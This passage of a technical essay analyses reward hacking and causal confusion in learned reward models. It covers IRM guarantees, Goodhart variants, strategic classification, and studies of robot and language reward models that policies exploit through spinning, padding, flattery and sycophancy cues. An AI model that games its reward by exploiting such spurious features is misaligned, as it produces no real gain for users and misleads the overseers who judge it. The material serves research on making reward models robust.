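There is also a proof in IRM's favor. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the input into X1 and X2 and admit every environment in which Y depends on X1 in the same fixed way. X2 may be related to the other variables in any way at all. They prove that a solution of the exact IRM problem then has the smallest possible worst-case error over all admitted environments, under these conditions:

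- Any continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X1.
- The representation has more dimensions than X1.
- For numerical targets, the probability density of Y given X1 is continuous. For classification, X1 never settles the label with certainty.

The proof has two main steps. First, the admitted environments include one where X2 is pure noise. A predictor that uses X2 can do no better there than the average of Y given X1, so that average is the best choice for the worst case. Second, if a representation responds to X2, two admitted environments can pair X2 with Y in opposite ways, so that the same feature value implies different labels. An invariant representation must therefore depend on X1 alone, and minimizing training error over such representations gives the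 same average.

The proof does not require linear relations or Gaussian noise, and it allows any continuous representation, so it covers much more than the earlier guarantees. But its first condition assumes most of what a developer would want to know. That condition fails in the example with the two environmental features, whose sum is invariant only in training. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found general conditions on the training environments that would ensure it holds in their setting. Their theorem also assumes an exact solution, so it gives no guarantee for IRMv1.

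Kamath and colleagues show that, for inputs with finitely many values, almost any two environments identify all the truly invariant representations under two conditions. The environments must differ through a few parameters, and every probability must be an analytic function of those parameters (roughly, one whose behavior in a small region determines it everywhere). If the functions are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relation can change outside the range they cover. Finding the invariant representations is also not always enough. In another of their examples, two different features are both invariant, and IRM picks the one with the lower training error even though its error is higher in some new environments.

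### What the environments must contain

IRM therefore needs environments in which the spurious relation varies and the wanted relation does not. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by changing how much the shortcut's strength differed between two environments. With no difference, IRM did no better than ERM. A small difference was often enough for some improvement, and larger ones tended to help more. Existing divisions of a dataset may not provide the right difference. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yana Dranker, He He and Yonatan Belinkov on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

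*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. If someone held the barometer's mercury down equally often at both weather stations, comparing the stations would not reveal that the reading was unreliable, however much they differed in temperature or altitude. If the wanted relation also changes between environments, IRM would discard it along with the shortcut. Guo and colleagues' digit example also gives reason to be cautious about environments that a network can recognize and that have very different shares of each label.

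Someone who knows which feature is spurious can build environments in which its correlation with the label varies, but could often remove the feature or rebalance the data instead. IRM would be more useful when the shortcut is unknown, but the user then has to trust that the shortcut's correlation with the label happens to vary across the available data sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable because they concern environments nobody has seen. For a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores, suitable environments would be sets of comparisons in which longer answers win at different rates, even though the judges want the same things from an answer.

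## Is optimizing a policy against a reward model an intervention?

A reward model that learns to score length has picked up a real pattern. An invented example shows how much this pattern helps prediction, and what happens when a policy exploits it. Let Q be an answer's quality, which is the true reward here. The reward model receives only an apparent-quality cue C, such as a confident and orderly style, and the length L, both on scales where zero is average:

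Q := N(0, 1)

C := Q + N(0, 1)

L := Q + N(0, 1)

The noise terms are all independent. The graph is C ← Q → L, so both cues are spurious predictors of the true reward. The best prediction of Q from both cues is (C + L)/3, with a mean squared error of 1/3, while the best prediction from C alone is C/2, with an error of 1/2. Anyone who judges reward models by held-out error will therefore keep length as an input.

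Now suppose a policy pads every answer, raising L by 6 without changing Q or C. Predicted reward rises by 2. Deleting L from the reward model's inputs would stop this, but the weight on C would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2, so adding 6 units of fake apparent quality would raise predicted reward by 3 instead of 2. When de Haan and colleagues hid the brake light, the network's input still included the pedestrian, a real cause of braking, whereas the feature that remains here is another symptom of quality.

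### Which relation the policy changes

It is only partly right to call policy optimization an intervention and reward hacking a case of causal confusion. The resemblance between padding a response and the prankster moving the barometer's needle by hand suggests this view.

For a fixed prompt, the true reward depends only on the whole response, so P(true reward | response) is the same whichever policy wrote it. A new policy changes only how often each response occurs, which is covariate shift. Spencer and colleagues argued the same about driving policies. A reward model that had learned the true reward of every possible response would also score padded responses correctly.

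The padding changes the relation between the true reward and the features. For given cues, the average quality is (C + L)/3 in the original answers and (C + L − 6)/3 after the padding. So the new policy causes a concept shift for a reward model that relies on these two cues.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves a general version of this for people who alter their features to get a better decision from a classifier. If the classifier uses only features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, the alterations change the probability of the outcome given the features. If it uses only causes of the outcome, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, the alterations produce only covariate shift. For a reward model that scores proofs, the number of correct steps might be such a cause, because a policy that increases it is writing better proofs.

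Relying on causes gives only partial protection, though. In one of Horowitz and Rosenfeld's tests, with simulated responses to a spam filter, a causal feature made the favorable outcome more likely within the range of the training data and less likely beyond it. A method that accounted for how people would alter their features, but ignored how those changes would affect the outcome, had an expected accuracy of 91.2% and an actual accuracy of 84.0%.

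### Selecting responses without altering them

Some ways of optimizing against a reward model leave the responses alone. In best-of-n sampling, the original policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Nobody lengthens anything. The KL-regularized objective also has an exact solution of this type:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the original policy, r the reward model, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is the formula for updating a belief on evidence, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, exact optimization is closer to conditioning on a high score than to setting a variable.

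Best-of-n has a similar formula. If no two responses tie, it multiplies the original probability of a response by n · F^(n−1), where F is the chance that a fresh response scores lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that both methods change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on the response's score. The score depends only on the features the reward model uses.

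It follows that neither method can open a gap between predicted and true reward if the reward model is right on average. Fix a prompt, let φ(y) be the features of response y and R(y) its true reward, and suppose that r(y) equals the mean of R among the original policy's responses with those features. Let the new policy be π(y) = π₀(y) · w(φ(y)). Then

E_π[R] = E_π₀[w(φ) · R] = E_π₀[w(φ) · E_π₀[R | φ]] = E_π₀[w(φ) · r] = E_π[r]

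The second step can replace each response's true reward with the average true reward of responses with the same features, because those responses all have the same weight w. The argument applies to one prompt at a time, since a reward model can be right on average over many prompts but wrong for each of them.

The table applies this to the invented example, with (C + L)/3 as the reward model. It assumes that Q, C and L fully describe a response, so that the KL divergence from the original policy is easy to compute.

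| New policy | KL divergence | Mean length | Mean predicted reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Exact KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.82 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Every answer padded by 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Every answer padded by 6 | 18 | 6.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Selection also favors long answers, and the selected answers are longer than their quality would suggest. But the weight of 1/3 already accounts for this, so the prediction is correct. The second and third policies are equally far from the original and write answers of nearly the same length, but only one of them improves quality, by 0.82.

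### Where predicted and true reward come apart

A gap can therefore occur only if the reward model is wrong about some responses the original policy could have written, or if the new policy changes how the features arise.

Errors of the first kind are most likely where data are thin. Suppose a reward model gives one response in 1,000 an absurdly high score. This barely affects its average error, and best-of-10 sampling meets such a response only 1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 meets at least one 63% of the time, and always selects it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some n when the reward model has errors of this sort. They also prove a limit for every method that can only sample from the original policy, look up the probabilities it assigns and query the reward model. In the worst case, such a method falls short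 of some better policy by at least

¼ · √(C* · ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the original policy's responses. C* is large when the better policy often writes responses that the original rarely writes. With ε² = 0.01 and C* = 100, the shortfall is 0.25.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed the decline in true reward under best-of-n, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Selection alone cannot lower the true reward if the reward model used for selection is right on average at every score, so the smaller reward models they optimized against must have overrated some of the top responses. Training those smaller models on more comparisons reduced the problem.

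More data helps only if it includes the relevant responses. Suppose the original policy in the invented example pads 1% of its answers by 6. An answer with C = 0 and L = 6 is then almost certainly padded, because noise would rarely produce such a mismatch, and its expected quality is close to 0 instead of 2. A flexible reward model could learn this. The best linear rule would only shift its weights to about 0.37 for C and 0.27 for L, so padding an answer by 6 would still raise its reward by about 1.6. If the original policy never padded, even unlimited samples from it would include no such mismatch.

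The second source of gaps is the training itself. Developers do not compute the exact optimum; they adjust a network's parameters in small steps until its responses score well. This process need not preserve the original proportions among responses with the same features. If padding is easier to learn than better reasoning, as Wang and colleagues argue, the network will reach a given score with more padded answers than the exact optimum would. The weight w then depends on more than the features, and the derivation above no longer applies. Without the KL penalty, that optimum is no longer even the target of training. As Korbak and colleagues note, the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which may be texts the original policy would practically never have written.

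Optimizing a policy intervenes on the reward model's features to the extent that training changes how those features are produced. Best-of-n sampling doesn't intervene, because it only selects among samples from an unchanged policy. Ordinary training can combine selection and intervention in any proportion.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. They note that selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, while the causal variant requires an intervention.

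The regressional variant arises because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise. If a developer used C itself as the reward, an answer with C = 4 would have an average quality of only 2. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for a measure that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected true reward rises with the measure, but only by the fraction

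Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

which is 1/2 for C. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, considers this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning supplies the discount. The rule (C + L)/3 has the discount built in.

Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call the regressional effect unavoidable, and in one sense it is, because the discount prevents disappointment but cannot recover the quality lost by choosing on imperfect cues. Choosing the best of 100 answers by quality itself would give an average quality of 2.51, while choosing by both cues gives 2.05 and choosing by C alone gives 1.77.

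El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure also depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal (the weak law) or starts to harm it (the strong law). A reward model could in principle learn to discount extreme readings, but they are rare in its training data.

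In the extremal variant, optimization moves the policy outside the range where people observed the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant say that either the learned rule is too simple to hold there, like the linear rule for the policy that sometimes pads, or the relation itself changes, as when wind exceeds what an instrument can register and the readings come out too low. Gao and colleagues suggest that length may indicate quality only up to a point, and they attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to this variant.

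Padding is an example of the causal variant, in the form Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone changes the measure and leaves everything else as it was, like a teacher who changes the grades. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal variant with answers that are long because they are informative, and write that selecting on length then yields longer answers that are no better. By Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction, this is true if the answers are lengthened, but it is too pessimistic about selection, because the longer answers from an unchanged policy would still be more informative on average.

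The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Padding by a trained policy is adversarial if the policy counts as an agent, and causal if it counts as part of the developer's own optimization. Gao and colleagues did not expect deliberate manipulation from the models they used in 2022, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models became capable of it.

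### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

All of these variants can occur even when the measure is carefully chosen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested their definition of hackable rewards in five settings where the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under a reference policy (their "base policy").

Their clearest case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow on a highway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the stand-in is average speed. Under the base policy, which imitates human drivers, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized policy parks cars on the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely and average speed rises, while the drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp, so the base policy supplied no evidence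 about this behavior. Parking on the ramps is also a new cause of high speed. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Unrestricted optimization also did worse than the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' four other settings, which included a language model and the control of insulin doses.

They prove a lower bound on the true reward that a new policy π earns. With ρ for the correlation under the base policy, and both gains in standard deviations under that policy,

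true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ stand-in gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_base − 1 over the new policy's behavior. It grows much faster than KL when the new policy does things the base policy rarely did.

In the invented example, ρ is 0.82. The exact optimum in the table has a χ² of 1.7, and the bound guarantees a gain in quality of 0.30, while the real gain is 0.82. Halving β doubles the real gain to 1.63, but the bound drops to −2.7 and no longer guarantees any gain. The policy that pads every answer by 1 also has a χ² of 1.7, but its bound is −0.43 and its real gain is 0. The bound is this conservative because it relies only on a correlation under the base policy, which is the same whether the new policy selects answers or pads them.

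### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification has studied similar shifts among people. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to decide on admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and a player called Contestant, with features x, then chooses new features x′ to maximize

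f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of the change. With f = 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes features only if that costs less than 2. A reward model corresponds roughly to Jury's classifier, the policy to Contestant and the KL penalty to the cost.

In that game, new features never change what the applicant deserves. Real applicants can also study. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, therefore define the improvement that a scoring rule f brings about as

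I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the quality the designer cares about. If I(f) is positive, the rule rewards improvement, and otherwise it rewards gaming. A rule that leads to padding has I = 0.

Rewarding an effect of Y can improve Y, so knowing whether a reward targets causes or effects is not always enough to predict improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues give an example with the graph X → Y → Z and a reward equal to Z. Let a change of a in X and b in Z have cost ½(1.25a² − 1.5ab + 1.25b²), so that raising both together has a lower cost than raising Z alone. The best response is then to raise Z by 1.25 and X by 0.75, and since X causes Y, Y rises by 0.75. By analogy, a reward for length could improve answers if it were easier for a policy to write long texts by adding substance than by repeating itself.

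Their main theorem says that a procedure which could always find a rule that rewards improvement would also solve a problem of causal inference. Suppose a procedure takes any joint distribution of features and outcome, together with any cost function, and either returns a rule with I > 0 or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose also that somebody knows which variables in a causal graph have an arrow between them, but not which way the arrows point. For length and quality, the proof goes as follows:

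1. Make quality the outcome, and choose costs so that changing length is free while changing anything else costs more than any score could repay.
2. If length causes quality, some change in length raises average quality. A rule that pays for exactly that change would work, so the procedure must return a rule.
3. If quality causes length, no change in length can affect quality. Any other path from length to quality would close a loop, and causal graphs have no loops. No rule can work, so the procedure must report failure.

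The answer thus gives the direction of the arrow, and one call per arrow gives the whole graph. The helpful change may depend on the original length, so Miller and colleagues add a copy of the original value to the features and penalize changes to the copy heavily enough to prevent them. The rule can then compare the new value with the original. They prove the assumption in step 2 for a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail in other models, such as one where Y is X times a random factor that averages zero, because X then affects Y but no setting of X raises Y's mean.

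Observational data generally cannot determine the direction of a causal arrow, so they cannot support a procedure of this kind on their own. For example, recorded comparisons may not show whether longer answers are better because length makes room for substance or because a writer with more substance needs more room. Miller and colleagues stress that the problem is still tractable, since experiments and background knowledge can supply what the data lack. A developer might also find a good reward by luck, since the theorem only rules out a method that always succeeds from observational data alone.

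Publishing a rule and observing how people respond is a kind of experiment. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023), an institution does this with a series of rules to learn the causal graph. For some cost functions, the paper's algorithm recovers the graph in as many rounds as there are variables. The paper assumes that no hidden variable influences two others, and that people understand the causal graph even though the institution does not.

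### A shift chosen to exploit the model

Policy optimization responds to the particular reward model it is run against. The developer fixes the reward model, and training then changes the policy based on the reward model's scores on many responses. Hardt and colleagues' game has the same order of play, since Contestant moves after seeing the classifier. The prankster who holds down the barometer's mercury, by contrast, does not know which forecasts rely on it, and invariant risk minimization treats new environments as given in advance, whatever predictor the developer ends up with.

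As another invented example, suppose a reward model has 1,000 irrelevant features and, through estimation error, gives each of them a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A shift of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.01, because the errors nearly cancel, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If a shift of the same length is chosen to follow the signs of the weights, the errors add up and raise the score by 0.32, about 32 times as much, with no gain in true reward. With a million such features, the factor would be 1,000.

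The shift also changes when the developer changes the reward model. In the two-cue example, if the policy incurs a penalty of d²/2 for faking d units of either cue, its best response to the reward model (C + L)/3 is to fake 1/3 of a unit of each, for an unearned score of 0.22. After the developer deletes L, the best response is to fake half a unit of C, for an unearned score of 0.25. Removing the spurious feature makes the predictions less accurate and the exploitation slightly worse. If the penalty for faking C is instead four times the penalty for faking L, the same deletion cuts the unearned score from 0.14 to 0.06.

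Whether to drop a feature thus depends partly on how easily a policy can fake the remaining ones. Held-out comparisons from the original policy do not show this. Testing the reward model on the last policy's answers is not enough either, because a reward model that scores all of them correctly still has different errors that the next policy can exploit.

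## Do learned reward models depend on spurious features?

Tien and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, optimized policies against them, and traced the resulting failures to particular features. They describe this as the first systematic study of causal confusion in preference-based reward learning. Their main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a target with its tip. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a programmed true reward, so the researchers could generate labels automatically and measure exactly how well a policy did.

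They trained an expert on the true reward and recorded runs in which it acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which gave 52,326 pairs when every run was compared with every other. In each pair, they labeled the run with the higher true reward as the better one. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table compares this policy with a reference policy trained directly on the true reward. The last three columns give the figure for the learned-reward policy first and the reference policy second.

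| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1.3% / 97.0% |

A policy can also do badly because its training got stuck before it found the behavior that the reward model scores highest. The learned-reward column rules this out as the main explanation, because in all three tasks the bad policy has a higher learned reward than the good reference policy. A better optimizer would have looked for behavior that scores even higher instead of settling on the reference policy.

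The same check can also reveal a fault in the optimizer, as it did for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the reference policy at 1,101, though their true rewards were 1,627 and 3,447. With 52,326 comparisons, the scores were 191 and 816. The trained policy was still poor, but the reward model now ranked the two correctly, so the optimizer was at fault. Tien and colleagues think more data fixed this reward model because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

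More data helped less in the main tasks. Between the smallest and largest datasets, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching, but from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding. The data are also less varied than the number of pairs suggests, since 324 runs of one expert with varying amounts of random noise cover only a small part of what a robot can do.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

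In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. The recordings included folded arms, and the reward model correctly scored them below successful reaches. But joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the recordings, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, so speed is a spurious feature.

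Such a small weight can matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the target is worth 1 point and the reward model adds 0.01 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by about 5 units, the error is about 0.05 points and rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But a policy that spins at 500 units collects 5 points from speed alone, five times what the target is worth.

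The Feeding robot moved its spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The error came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a feature that does affect the true reward. To simplify, let d be this position along a line from front to back, with d = 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of the face. The true reward includes −|d|. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, so a model that learned to reward d made almost no mistakes on them. Behind the head, at d = 0.2, the correct contribution is −0.2, but the learned one is +0.2.

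Deleting inputs can repair the first kind of error but not the second. In Reacher, performance got worse almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs, and removing them all improved it drastically. In Feeding, removing the irrelevant inputs didn't appear to help, because the reward model needs the spoon's position. The mask search of de Haan and colleagues would have the same limitation, since the right mask keeps this feature. The Feeding data are missing runs in which the spoon goes too far. This is the covariate shift that Spencer and colleagues described in imitation learning.

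The Itch Scratching robot's reward model favored movement in two joints, which led the robot to flail in circles. The model also did not distinguish signed distance from absolute distance.

### Errors that test accuracy does not reveal

Real labels contain mistakes, so Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. One judge chose between runs with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better run, which made about 2.9% of the labels wrong. Another skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. In both cases the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. In one experiment, training on more comparisons from the first judge made the policies even worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Across the study, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than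 models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states, ignoring differences that cannot affect which policy is best. The table shows where the extra error lies by giving each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, first on states like those in the recordings and then on states the policy reached during its own training.

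| Reward model | Recorded states | Policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Noisy labels (Feeding) | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Perfect labels (Feeding) | 0.165 | 0.130 |

In both comparisons, the reward model that was more accurate on the recordings was less accurate in the states the policy visited, so choosing by fit to the recordings would select the wrong model each time, as with de Haan and colleagues' Pong policies. Larger networks can still do better than small ones, though. They steadily improved performance in Feeding with the largest dataset, while in Reacher performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network.

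Hiding a relevant feature caused one of the largest failures. When the Feeding reward model had no information about what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in 4.0% of trials. It succeeded in 97.3% when the reward model had every relevant feature as input. (The reward model in the main experiment also had every relevant feature, but the success rate there was 60.3%, so results on this task vary a lot with the setup.) A policy that also lacked the food information but was trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of trials, so the robot could feed someone well without it. The reward model, however, needed this information to distinguish good feeding from bad, and without it put too much weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint movements.

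Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even when the reward model had all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones, the labels were perfect, and Tien and colleagues increased both the data and the size of the network. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last touch and does not press too hard. The network apparently relied on simple correlates because they were easier to learn than this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, so that the network no longer had to learn the combination.

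### One dataset, several possible goals

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks built to make learned reward models depend on spurious features. "Offline" means that the learner can ask for comparisons only between previously recorded runs.

In three of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stays there, calm water is a sign of success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. A policy can then earn full reward by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or color is the same in 90% of the training cases and varies in the test cases.

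Chen and colleagues compared ordinary preference learning with three methods that choose which comparisons to request. Two were existing methods that consider one pair at a time. The third, their own IMPEC, keeps a range of plausible reward models and picks the run whose place in an overall ranking would narrow that range the most. It places the run by comparing it with a few others. Because the ranking is complete, this also determines how the run compares with every run already ranked. Sorting 100 runs therefore yields 4,950 ordered or tied pairs from far fewer questions.

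On the task where a strip of lava separates the agent from the goal, ordinary preference learning earned an average true reward of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five training runs, and IMPEC earned 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the large spread in ordinary preference learning to some runs learning the spurious goal instead of the right one. IMPEC had the highest mean on five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, since each method had only five training runs. Every method did badly on the sixth task, in which the agent had to go to a particular door.

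### Editing a response to isolate one cue

A robot's reward model has a few dozen named inputs, and researchers can remove one or look up its weight. They can't do this for length or flattery in a language reward model, which takes text as input and has no separate input for either. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't show whether length itself raises the score, because long responses may score higher because they are long or because careful writers tend to write more.

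Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as the average change in score when somebody changes that attribute and nothing else:

effect = E[ R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) ]

Here x is the prompt, R is the reward model, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. No one has perfect pairs like these, so Reber and colleagues use a language model to rewrite responses. The model also makes unintended changes, which RATE corrects for by rewriting twice and comparing the two rewrites.

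One of their tests used film reviews that began with a vowel and were full of typing errors. A reward model gave one such review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of errors, so comparing them plausibly suggests that the first letter makes no difference. Over many reviews, the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the two simpler estimates moved away from zero.

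Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score independently of everything else. The first assumption may not fully hold for length, because rewriters tend to add detail when they lengthen a text and remove it when they shorten one. On several leading reward models of the time, simple averages showed much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. They also found that a reward model designed to correct another model's length bias had improved less than the averages suggested, and may have started to penalize complexity.

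### How language reward models respond to edits

When an edit changes a reward model's score, that is a fault only if the edit changes the true reward less, and measuring that takes human judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate one of five features at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models.

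Averaged over all the preference models tested, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of cases. The reward models were no more inclined than people to choose the flattering version, but three commercial chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

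These percentages measure how often the reward model scores the edited answer higher, not by how much. The hypothetical reward model (C + L)/3, which predicts quality from apparent quality and length, would always choose the longer of two otherwise identical answers, even though its predictions are right on average for the original policy's answers. An edit test therefore shows what a policy could gain by padding, but it is weak evidence of how well the reward model predicts quality on ordinary data.

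A weak pattern in the labels can become a strong preference in a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons on which all four reward models had trained. When exactly one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When exactly one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If jargon were the only difference between two responses, 54.4% would correspond to a score gap of 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry model. This gap is small, but the response with jargon would score higher in every such pair. On the edited pairs, the amount of the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

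*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It mostly used questions with known answers, so it could hold correctness fixed without human judges.

The test for length bias used a language model to make correct solutions to school mathematics problems wordier, which raised their average length from 171 to 477 words. Each reward model then scored the correct solutions against incorrect ones of ordinary length. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, favored the correct solution much more often when it was wordy, while several newer models favored it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected, so that the models sometimes scored a short wrong solution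 above a long correct one.

Hedging had a more uniform effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer, all five reward models scored it below the same answer without the hedge. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at identifying that answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with users by adding a wrong suggestion to the user's question and leaving the answers unchanged. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, counting only questions they got right without the suggestion. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%, so high scores on standard benchmarks don't guarantee resistance to this cue. Moving the correct choice around in a multiple-choice list also changed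 the results by 2% to 28%. Fein and colleagues report that scores rise or fall with how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models, but this is a correlation (about 0.1 on average), and such texts may differ in other ways.

All these tests require someone to think of the cue first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for why a reward model scored one response higher than another, then uses edited responses to filter them. It produced six candidate biases from 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. These biases are more specific than attributes such as length or confidence.

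### Whether policies use the cues

A reward model may depend on a spurious cue that a policy never exploits, because the policy doesn't discover it or finds a better way to raise its score. Length is the cue with the most evidence. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Prasann Singhal and others that rewarding length alone reproduces most of the improvement that chatbots get from reinforcement learning from human feedback. This suggests that much of the improvement came from judges who themselves favored long answers, though it doesn't prove that the usual reward models measure only length. The same paper reports that correcting for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automated judge, raised its agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

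Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two chatbots against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the chatbots' benchmark scores before and after training, with the average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words) in brackets.

| Chatbot | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) |
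| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) |

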